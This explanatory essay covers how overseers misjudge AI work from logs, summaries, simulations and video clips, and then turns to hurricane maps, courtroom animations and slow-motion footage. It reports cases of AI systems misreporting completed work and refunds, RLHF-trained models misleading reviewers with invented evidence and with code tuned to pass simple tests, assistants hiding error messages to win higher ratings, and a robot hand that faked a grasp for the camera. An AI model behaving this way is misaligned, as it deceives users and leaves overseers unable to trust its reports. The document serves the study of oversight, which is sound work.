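# Judging AI behavior from previews, renderings and summaries instead of real outcomes

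## What overseers see, what happens, and how the difference is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person checks what the system does and accepts, corrects or stops it. That person rarely sees the result itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise a web agent, an AI system that operates a browser for its user. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

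The log in that case was a stand-in, meaning anything an overseer looks at in place of the outcome. The cart in the browser was the outcome check, an independent test of what happened that can be used to score the overseer's judgment. Overseers need stand-ins because nobody has time to trace every refund or read every line of code, and some actions need a decision before they have any outcome. The practical question is how often judgments made from a stand-in disagree with the outcome, and whether the errors are mostly approvals of bad work or rejections of good work.

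### What each stand-in leaves out

A simulation computes how a robot or agent would perform in a modelled world, and it contains only what its builders put in. Simulations often model contact between surfaces poorly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, also lists human behavior as a weakness, along with quantities that are hard to set correctly, such as friction and mass. Viewers may not be able to see these flaws. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), many simulators save computation by simplifying contact or advancing time in coarse steps, and the resulting motions can look plausible but differ from a real robot's.

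A recorded clip shows part of a real event, but it leaves out whatever happened outside the frame or before and after the recording, and it doesn't directly show force or weight. A generated clip has these limits too, and its contents are also predicted. Such clips come from a world model, which predicts what will happen after given actions, often as video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested robot controllers using eight-second clips generated by a world model. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

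A log lists the steps an agent took and the replies it received, but it may not record the state of the world after the last step. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test with a forged reply from a shopping site. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the standard success code, and finished without checking the order's status. A log of that run would accurately record the reply the agent received, even though the reply itself was false.

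A model-written summary is shorter than the log, and it adds the model's own claims about what the steps achieved. One coding agent in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) announced "All tasks complete" after a database migration. Two tests had passed, but its code skipped required indexes in some cases. A test result covers only the behavior that the test exercises. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of programming tasks built around this gap. In some of them, an AI agent delivered code with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the available checks but broke a requirement or failed on an edge case.

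A preview shows the overseer a proposed action before it happens. A permission prompt, for example, shows the text of a command, but the overseer has to work out which files the command will change and whether anyone needs them.

### Where the errors come from

Sometimes the stand-in is wrong, as the log was about the cart. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Nothing in the message hints at the error, so the customer would need a second source to detect it.

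In other cases the viewer has the evidence but misreads it, as some of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied did with evidence of a silent defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as copying down the wrong price.

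A third source of error is that developers may have trained or selected the system to look good in the stand-in. The best-studied way this happens is through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the raters judged from a stand-in, training rewards whatever looks good there.

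*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences mathematically. Its example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands and can redirect error messages so that the user doesn't see them. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched system 0. A rater who sees an error message values the run at −5. A rater who sees no message, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant did nothing or hid a failure, values the run at −2.5. The hidden failure is therefore rated 2.5 points higher than the visible one, although both did the same damage, so training on such comparisons favors hiding errors. This advantage shrinks as the rater becomes more suspicious, but it disappears only if the rater is certain that no message means a failure.

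Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value a rater would expect after seeing only the visible part. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive. RLHF maximizes G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy (the trained controller that chooses the system's next action) falls short of the best possible one, it either inflates its apparent performance or gives up true value to make a good impression, or both. An assistant that clutters its output with needlessly detailed logs is giving up true value in this way. The proof assumes that the rater does not know how the assistant behaves. A rater who knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly would make no systematic error, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

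In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved more of the trained models' output, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but the share of correct output barely changed. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

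Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs after the model's training than before, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones now passed the few simple tests that reviewers tend to write. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate what reviewers check. When they rewarded full correctness instead, the model misled reviewers far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Both models had about 7 billion parameters and were weak by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, though the argument from hidden error messages does not depend on a model's size.

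Selection can have the same effect without any training. A developer who tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best-looking results will tend to choose one that looks better than it is.

### Rates of disagreement

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad according to an outcome check. A reviewer who sees only the log approves 78 of the good actions and 12 of the bad. The reviewer's judgment disagrees with the outcome on 14 actions, the 2 good ones rejected and the 12 bad ones approved. This 14% disagreement rate is much lower than the false approval rate, the share of bad actions that the reviewer approved, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate, the share of good actions that the reviewer rejected, is 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. Precision, the share of approved actions that were good, is 78 out of 90, or 87%, so 13% of the approved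 actions are bad.

This reviewer's approval rate is 90%. Very different reviewers could produce the same figure from the same 100 actions:

| Reviewer | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Approval rate | Disagreement | False approval rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 78 | 12 | 90% | 14% | 60% | 87% |
| Rejects ten bad actions | 80 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 89% |
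| Rejects ten actions at random (average) | 72 | 18 | 90% | 26% | 90% | 80% |
| Rejects ten good actions | 70 | 20 | 90% | 30% | 100% | 78% |
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

An approval rate by itself is not evidence of accuracy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, most of them probably for safe commands. If 3 commands in 100 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected 3 in 100 at random. The disagreement rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who approves everything scores better on it than one who rejects ten actions at random, though neither is exercising any judgment.

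The results also depend on how common bad actions are. If the reviewer in the example had the same false approval and false rejection rates but faced 100 actions of which only 2 were bad, expected disagreement would fall from 14% to less than 4% and precision would rise to 99%, though the reviewer would still approve more than half of the bad actions. Disagreement and precision can therefore be compared between two settings only if the share of bad actions in each is known. False approval and false rejection rates are easier to compare, as long as the errors are about equally hard to spot in both settings.

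### Scores and correlations

Some overseers give a score instead of a verdict. For example, an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another system did its task, may report its confidence from 0 to 1. Researchers often grade such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random good case gets a higher score than a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The reviewer in the example, whose only scores are "approve" and "reject", agrees with the outcome on 86 actions out of 100 but has an AUROC of only 0.69, counting ties as half. Advani found that no LLM judge had an AUROC above 0.65 on one set of agent tasks or above 0.54 on another. AUROC alone does not determine how many bad cases are approved, because that also depends on the score the overseer requires for approval.

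When a stand-in such as a robot simulation predicts success rates, researchers often report the Pearson correlation between predicted and real rates. This number, from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, and any rising line gives a 1. If a simulation predicts success rates of 30%, 40% and 50% for three controllers that really succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is 30 points too low. The Gemini Robotics Team found a similar pattern when testing one controller under several conditions. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. The predictions were still useful for telling which conditions were harder, but someone deciding whether the robot succeeds often enough to use would have needed the absolute rate.

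*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using correlation to judge whether two raters agree. In its example, one rater scores low cases higher and high cases lower than the other does, yet the rank correlation is 0.94. Correlation can also be low when measurements nearly agree. In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, a sensor's blood oxygen readings correlated poorly with those of a reference device because blood oxygen hardly varied among the measurements, but the average difference was only 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, if a group of robot controllers all succeed about equally often, a simulation could predict each one's success rate almost correctly and still show a low correlation.

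### When the outcome check is only a better stand-in

All these measures treat the outcome check as the truth. Inspecting the cart or the database comes close to that. Code is usually checked with tests hidden from the agent, which can reject working solutions or accept broken ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. Three experts had screened each task before OpenAI released the collection, but engineers still found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, in one case a function name that the task description never mentioned, and so rejected working solutions. The audit covered tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently,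 where faulty tests are likely to be more common, so these percentages do not describe all 500.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a pipeline of AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers counted 249. The engineers flagged 9.4% of the tasks for tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass, and the pipeline flagged 4.1%.

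Expert review can catch what tests miss, but it is also noisy. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, nearly all of which had passed the hidden tests. After adjusting for noise, METR found that roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough to merge. It estimated the noise by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who did not know which changes were which, approved 68% of the human-written ones.

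Faults in the outcome check distort the measured rates. In the 100-action example, the reviewer approved 12 of the 20 bad actions, a false approval rate of 60%. If overly strict tests fail four good actions that the reviewer approved, the measured rate rises to 16 out of 24, or 67%. If weak tests instead pass four of the 12 bad actions that the reviewer approved, the measured rate drops to 8 out of 16, or 50%. The second distortion is harder to notice because the reviewer and the tests have missed the same defects.

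## A robot hand that appeared to hold a ball

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The experiment shows how training on people's judgments of a clip can reward the appearance of success.

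### Learning a goal from short clips

Some goals are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with people's choices. While an agent acts in a simulated world, the system shows a person two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them. As in RLHF for language models, a reward model learns to predict these choices and supplies the agent's reward. As the agent changes, people compare new clips and the reward model learns from those too.

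The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of these numbers for the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

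Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%. This allows for occasional slips, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. The reward model will learn a consistent mistake as if it were a preference, and collecting more ratings will only reinforce the error.

The clips worked well on most tasks. For eight simulated robotics tasks, the researchers hid the known reward function from the agent and used it to check outcomes. With 700 human comparisons per task, each taking three to five seconds, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On one task, human choices worked better than choices computed from the true reward, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Another simulated robot learned to do backflips from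 about 900 comparisons. But in the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be too confusing to judge.

### The grasping illusion

A grasp is harder to judge from a clip than a backflip because it can look like a near miss. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about the same research, describes a robot hand that appeared to grasp an object but was only hovering between it and the camera. The clip was a flat image, so a hand in front of an object could look much like a hand around it. Presumably the hand crossed the camera's line of sight by chance in some early clips and raters preferred those clips. The reward model would then have scored that position highly, and training would have produced more of it. This required no notion of a rater or intention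 to deceive, since hovering in the right place earned reward and was probably easier to learn than closing the fingers around something.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier for raters to estimate, and wrote that this addressed "this particular problem". Giving the reward model the exact position of the hand would not have solved it, because the model learns what counts as good only from the raters' choices. The post does not report how often the hand fooled raters before or after the change, so the false approval rate is unknown.

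The lines could help a rater see that the hand was too close to the camera, but not whether it was gripping the object firmly enough to lift it. A hand that touched the object without holding it might still have looked successful. Raising the hand to see whether the object comes with it would be a better check. Somebody also had to notice the trick before anyone could design a cue against it, and tricks are easier to notice in a simulation that researchers can inspect from any angle than in a real workplace.

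DeepMind (2020) later cited the case to warn about replacing written goals with human feedback. People often find it easier to judge an outcome than to specify it, but a reward model trained on mistaken judgments can have loopholes of its own.

### When hiding an error earns more than avoiding it

Lang and colleagues, who mention the robot hand as an earlier example, use the same formula for raters' choices. They replace the sums R₁ and R₂ with G_obs, the value a rater would expect from the visible part of each run.

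Their theory compares the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overestimate it more, on average, than they overestimate the best policy, and it also looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

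RLHF cannot settle on a worse policy without at least one of these faults, because a policy's apparent value, its average G_obs, equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy is worse than the best one but looks better, its apparent value minus its true value must be greater than the best policy's. That requires either more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always give the rater the same view.

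Lang and colleagues' software assistant, for example, first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. Suppose that hiding a failure loses 1 more point, because people dislike concealment, and that the installation succeeds only 20% of the time. Trying to install CUDA then loses 2 points on average even if the assistant is open about errors, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers.

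The rater sees only a log. If CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error, the log is identical to one from an assistant that stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that this log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The table shows the average value of each policy for this rater and for a much more suspicious one.

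| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 10% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −1.8 | 2.52 | −1.32 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the trusting rater, training selects the policy that hides errors, although it is the worst of the three. This policy scores 11 points the 20% of the time it succeeds, and otherwise produces a log that the rater values at 0.4, so it averages 2.52. An assistant that avoids the error by stopping always gets 0.4. A more suspicious rater cannot reverse this order, because stopping and a hidden failure leave the same log and must get the same value, while the assistant that tries also has a chance of success.

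Suspicion changes how hiding an error compares with showing it. With these numbers, once the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, training selects the assistant that tries CUDA and shows any error. The rater now judges that assistant correctly, but it is still 2 points worse than one that stops. This is overjustification, in which the assistant openly takes a bad gamble because stopping would look like concealment.

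A different remedy is to tell the learning system what the rater can and cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four small cases. The method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. Using the method requires knowing what a rater would believe after seeing each possible log, which differs from person to person.

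Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to infer what the rater values. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so we cannot tell from ratings how much people value each kind of success. The white lines in the grasping task avoided this problem by making two situations that had looked alike look different. The equivalent for the software assistant would be a log from which it cannot remove error messages.

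### Measuring the effect on people

Lang and colleagues modeled their raters mathematically, whereas Wen and colleagues tested people. The questions in Wen and colleagues' study each had two possible answers and came from QuALITY, a collection based on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

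The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and correct judgments earned them more money. They could consult the passage or run the program until their time ran out. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare different models' answers.

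The table puts the false approval rates reported earlier beside the changes in approval and in overall disagreement:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Disagreement with the outcome check | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

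In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer but ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In programming, one rater was completely certain that a program was correct after it passed all four of the rater's own tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

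Training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The programming raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed those tests, but only 0.49 with whether it was correct. The problem was that the reward imitated human approval well, so a developer who checked it against the raters' verdicts would have found that it matched them better than the full set of tests did.

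Wen and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in their programming model's internal activity. They adapted a detector, built by other researchers, that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a side effect of training.

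### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues' study is now more useful as history than as a forecast. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also object to it in detail in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that faults in the study's setup made the effect much larger than it would be under ordinary RLHF.

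Chandna and colleagues found that, in the code for the question-answering experiments, the reward model never received the passage and the model being trained received only its opening. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in about 88% of cases it answered no. The trained model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

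Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model but without human raters. With nearly the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In a third run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original fall in accuracy with rising reward also depended on the older model or its instructions, and they did not test which.

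In a reply included in an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also said that shortening inputs is common in reinforcement learning software. They had not instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded them for it.

Despite this objection, the raters did approve more of these models' wrong answers after training. But the QuALITY figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF raises false approval, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. The objection is weaker for the programming result. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the shortened problems contributed to that result, but say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

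The disagreement is partly about how much a realistic judge would see. A reward model without the passage judges from the argument alone, as a hurried person might. The design is a fair test of the danger if people will review AI work that way, but too pessimistic if they will have the source and enough time to use it.

### Rating behavior before it happens

Judging clips instead of real outcomes also lets a person reject a dangerous action before any robot takes it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST that is built around this idea. The system learns a world model from recorded behavior, then uses it to generate new behavior. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system trains a reward model on the labels. The agent starts work only when the user is satisfied with the reward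 model.

ReQueST searches for four kinds of invented behavior to show the user: behavior the reward model is unsure about, behavior it scores very highly, behavior it scores very poorly, and behavior unlike anything the user has already labeled. The high-scoring examples are a check for loopholes. If the reward model mistakenly gives a high score to a useless trick, the search should find it, and the user can label it correctly before the agent can use it.

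Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users who labeled every step correctly. In one task an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap, and during training it started so far from the trap that it rarely went near it. Methods that learned only from real movements never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time when later started beside it. ReQueST generated imaginary visits to the trap and showed them to the user during training, and its agent never entered the trap.

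*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so the system could learn a world model from their movements. One contractor then spent about 10 hours rating generated clips, drawing a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

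The ReQueST agents had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than an agent that learned by ordinary trial and error, which fell more than 900 times even in the easiest arena. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. However, the ReQueST agents were less capable, collecting two apples on average while the other agent collected all three.

In a second arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The ordinary agent kept its reward high by pushing the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent learned from the ratings instead and was the only one that could do the task. The ratings also had a loophole. They rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent could have scored well by standing beside one forever. Rahtz and colleagues anticipated this and programmed a bonus for eating the apple.

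ReQueST depends on an accurate world model, as does testing robots in generated video. It also depends on the rater. Searching for high-scoring behavior can expose a mistake in the reward model if the rater recognizes the behavior as bad. A rater who believed the hovering hand was holding the ball would also approve a generated clip of it, and the search would then supply more clips like it.

Rahtz and colleagues openly assume that people can recognize an unsafe state, or at least the approach to one. Future AI systems may tamper with their surroundings in ways people cannot recognize. Some dangers also give little warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor looks safe until its fingers open. Raters can judge less urgent decisions after learning the consequences, as in some experiments with AI advice, but that would be too late to save the cup.

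## Storm maps, courtroom animations and slow-motion video

The clips that fooled the robot hand's raters left out depth. But even an accurate picture can mislead people who mistake a feature of the picture for a feature of the event. Psychologists have measured this error with weather maps, animated reconstructions and slowed-down video. However, people usually rate streets and landscapes much the same from photographs as they do in person.

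### A cone that seems to show a growing storm

When a hurricane approaches, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone showing where the center of the storm may go. The cone starts at the storm and widens in the direction of travel because forecasts become less certain further ahead. Forecasters base its width on five years of past forecasts, so that the center has about a 66% chance of staying inside. The width does not show the storm's size. In 2025, for example, the cone was due to shrink because forecasting had improved. According to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*, errors in predicting a storm's path one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75% in 20 years.

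Many people still read the cone as a picture of a growing storm. In a 2016 experiment, Ruginski and colleagues showed about 200 people a hurricane forecast in one of five forms and asked how much damage the storm would do to an oil platform. Three forms were versions of the cone, one was a single line, and one was an ensemble display, which draws many possible tracks on the same map. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) report in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* that people who saw a cone expected more damage at the center of the forecast later in the storm's course than earlier, while people who saw the ensemble display expected less.

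More damage could mean a larger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla and colleagues asked about size and wind speed separately. They analyzed answers from 179 University of Utah students, who each saw either cones or ensemble displays. A red dot marked an oil rig, and a circle or gauge showed the storm's starting size or wind speed. The students had to assume that the hurricane hit the rig and pick the storm's size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither display gave any reason to expect a change, so the accurate answer was always the starting value.

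At the center of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised the storm's size by 0.69 of a step and its wind speed by 0.85 of a step more than students who saw the tracks. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group wrongly agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing over time, compared with 39% of the track group. Only 39% of the cone group correctly agreed that forecasters were less certain about the path as time passed, compared with 53% of the track group.

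The tracks caused an error too. They spread out away from the center of the forecast, and students who saw them judged the wind to be weaker at rigs farther from the center. Their ratings fell by about 0.04 of a step for every 10 kilometers, or about 1.6 steps over 400 kilometers, which was twice as fast as with the cone. But the instructions said to assume that the storm hit the rig, so a lower chance of a hit was no reason to expect weaker wind.

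### The pull of a single track

An ensemble display shows only a sample of the paths a storm could take, so a town between two lines may be in as much danger as a town on one of them. The danger depends on how densely the lines cover the area. To test whether viewers understood this, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students maps with two oil rigs about 100 kilometers apart, only one of which lay on a line. The students had to choose the rig that would suffer more damage, and the right answer was always the one nearer the center of the forecast. Another 35 students did the same task but could also answer "equal damage".

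| Experiment | Rig on a track | Chose nearer rig | Chose farther rig | Chose equal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Nearer | 98.3% | 1.7% | – |
| Two options | Farther | 55.8% | 44.2% | – |
| Three options | Nearer | 85.7% | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Three options | Farther | 32.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% |

When the track ran through the farther rig, students chose correctly among three options in only about a third of trials. They often gave more weight to that single line than to the pattern formed by all the others, even though its exact position depended on which paths the map happened to include. Residents reading such a map might prepare for a storm if a line crosses their town and worry too little if none does. Padilla and colleagues therefore recommend ensemble displays for judging patterns or whole areas, but not single points.

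A map with just one line can also mislead because a hurricane's effects reach far beyond its center. PreventionWeb calls this the "skinny line" problem and says the cone did much to fix it. But the cone also encouraged a different misreading. Cone maps used to show warnings only along the coast, but hurricanes have caused some of their worst recent damage inland, so newer versions show inland warnings too. In a 2025 presentation, the National Hurricane Center advised people to focus on watches, warnings and the risk of individual hazards.

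Changing the cone's design may not be enough to prevent mistakes. When 43 non-experts estimated the paths of nine storms from the standard cone and two alternatives, the new designs did not change where they looked or improve their interpretations. Explaining the displays might help more. Padilla and colleagues told their students little about them, and acknowledge that a fuller explanation might have reduced the errors. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment had ever experienced a hurricane, so people on the Gulf Coast might do better.

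### Fast and slow reading

Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2018) offer a general account of such errors in *Decision making with visualizations*, a review of research from several fields. It applies dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic decisions from slower, deliberate ones. A viewer who reads the cone quickly starts with its most noticeable feature, the widening border. Larger shapes on a map usually stand for larger things, so the storm seems to grow. To read the cone slowly, the viewer must remember that the width represents uncertainty and work out what that implies.

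Padilla and colleagues ran a computer model of visual attention on their hurricane maps, and the results give the account some support. The model identified the cone's border and center line as its most noticeable features, and in the ensemble display it identified the spread of the tracks. These features seemed to shape the students' answers. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not record where the students looked.

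The review reports four findings that recur across fields. Noticeable features attract attention, which can help or harm a decision. The way a graphic represents data can bias viewers, as the cone's border does. People decide faster and better when a display suits their task. Viewers' prior knowledge can change how they interpret a display. A designer can therefore make the important feature the most noticeable one, or teach viewers what a misleading feature means, although the research on slow motion shows that teaching has limits.

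### Animations in court

Lawyers sometimes show jurors an animation of an event that nobody filmed. Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn tested the effect of such animations in 1997 with a case in which a person had either fallen or jumped from a roof. According to Norris (2012) in *New Voices*, mock jurors learned that the body had landed either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet from the building, and some saw an animation that agreed or conflicted with this evidence.

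Someone who lands farther out must have left the roof faster. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the horizontal speed is roughly the distance divided by that time. A fall from a 50-foot roof takes about 1.8 seconds. Landing 5 to 10 feet away requires a horizontal speed of about 2 to 4 miles per hour, which is walking pace. Landing 20 to 25 feet away requires about 8 to 10 miles per hour, which suggests a running jump.

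Jurors judged the case more accurately when the animation matched the physical evidence, but when it conflicted with that evidence, a significant number came to believe that someone who had slipped could land 20 to 25 feet away. Norris attributes this to people being poor at intuitive physics. An animation can make an impossible fall look natural because its makers decide how the body moves. Jurors who don't know how far a falling body should travel cannot use the written evidence to correct what the animation shows.

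In a later mock murder trial, 238 undergraduates read a transcript and heard the defendant's testimony. Some also saw an animation of his version of events, while others saw still images or no visuals. The odds of an acquittal were about five times as high with the animation, which would raise a 50% chance of acquittal to about 84%. This result combines two versions of the trial, one in which other testimony supported the defendant's account and one in which it did not. The animation only illustrated what the defendant had already said, so it gave jurors no new evidence that he was telling the truth.

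Animations can also increase hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable a past event was. In a University of Illinois study of 117 undergraduates, animated reconstructions could double this bias. Norris found that people assigned blame for an animated car accident differently depending on whether they saw it from above or from inside a car.

Lawyers can choose an animation's point of view to suit their case. In *Connecticut v. Murtha*, a police officer faced a manslaughter charge for shooting a suspect during a traffic pursuit. The defense combined footage from a patrol car with a short animation of the suspect's car approaching, as the officer might have seen it. The jury acquitted the officer, but nobody can tell how much the animation contributed to the verdict.

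Some animations are based on much better evidence. After a Delta Air Lines plane crashed at Dallas/Fort Worth airport in 1985, the US National Transportation Safety Board made a 45-minute reconstruction from the flight recorder and recorded conversations with air traffic control. Animations like this can help people follow a complicated sequence of events. Norris also describes an experiment in which mock jurors who had seen an animation remembered expert testimony better two weeks later. But jurors cannot tell from the images alone whether the movements came from a flight recorder or from one side's account.

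These experiments probably don't show how often animations change real verdicts. Norris (2014) points out in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* that mock jurors are not accountable for their decisions and that experiments usually vary only one or two things. In a real trial, the other side can challenge an animation, and the judge can tell jurors how to treat it.

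### Slow motion and intent

Slowed footage has a better claim to accuracy than an animation because every frame is real, but it shows events taking longer than they did. A jury convicted John Lewis of the 2007 killing of a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop. He appealed, partly on the grounds that repeated slow-motion replays of the shooting had made a reflex look intentional. The court rejected the argument.

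Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse later tested the idea in four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and a video of a prohibited tackle in American football. People who saw the shooting in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had acted intentionally. According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, slow motion also made viewers think the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet and had more opportunity to avoid it.

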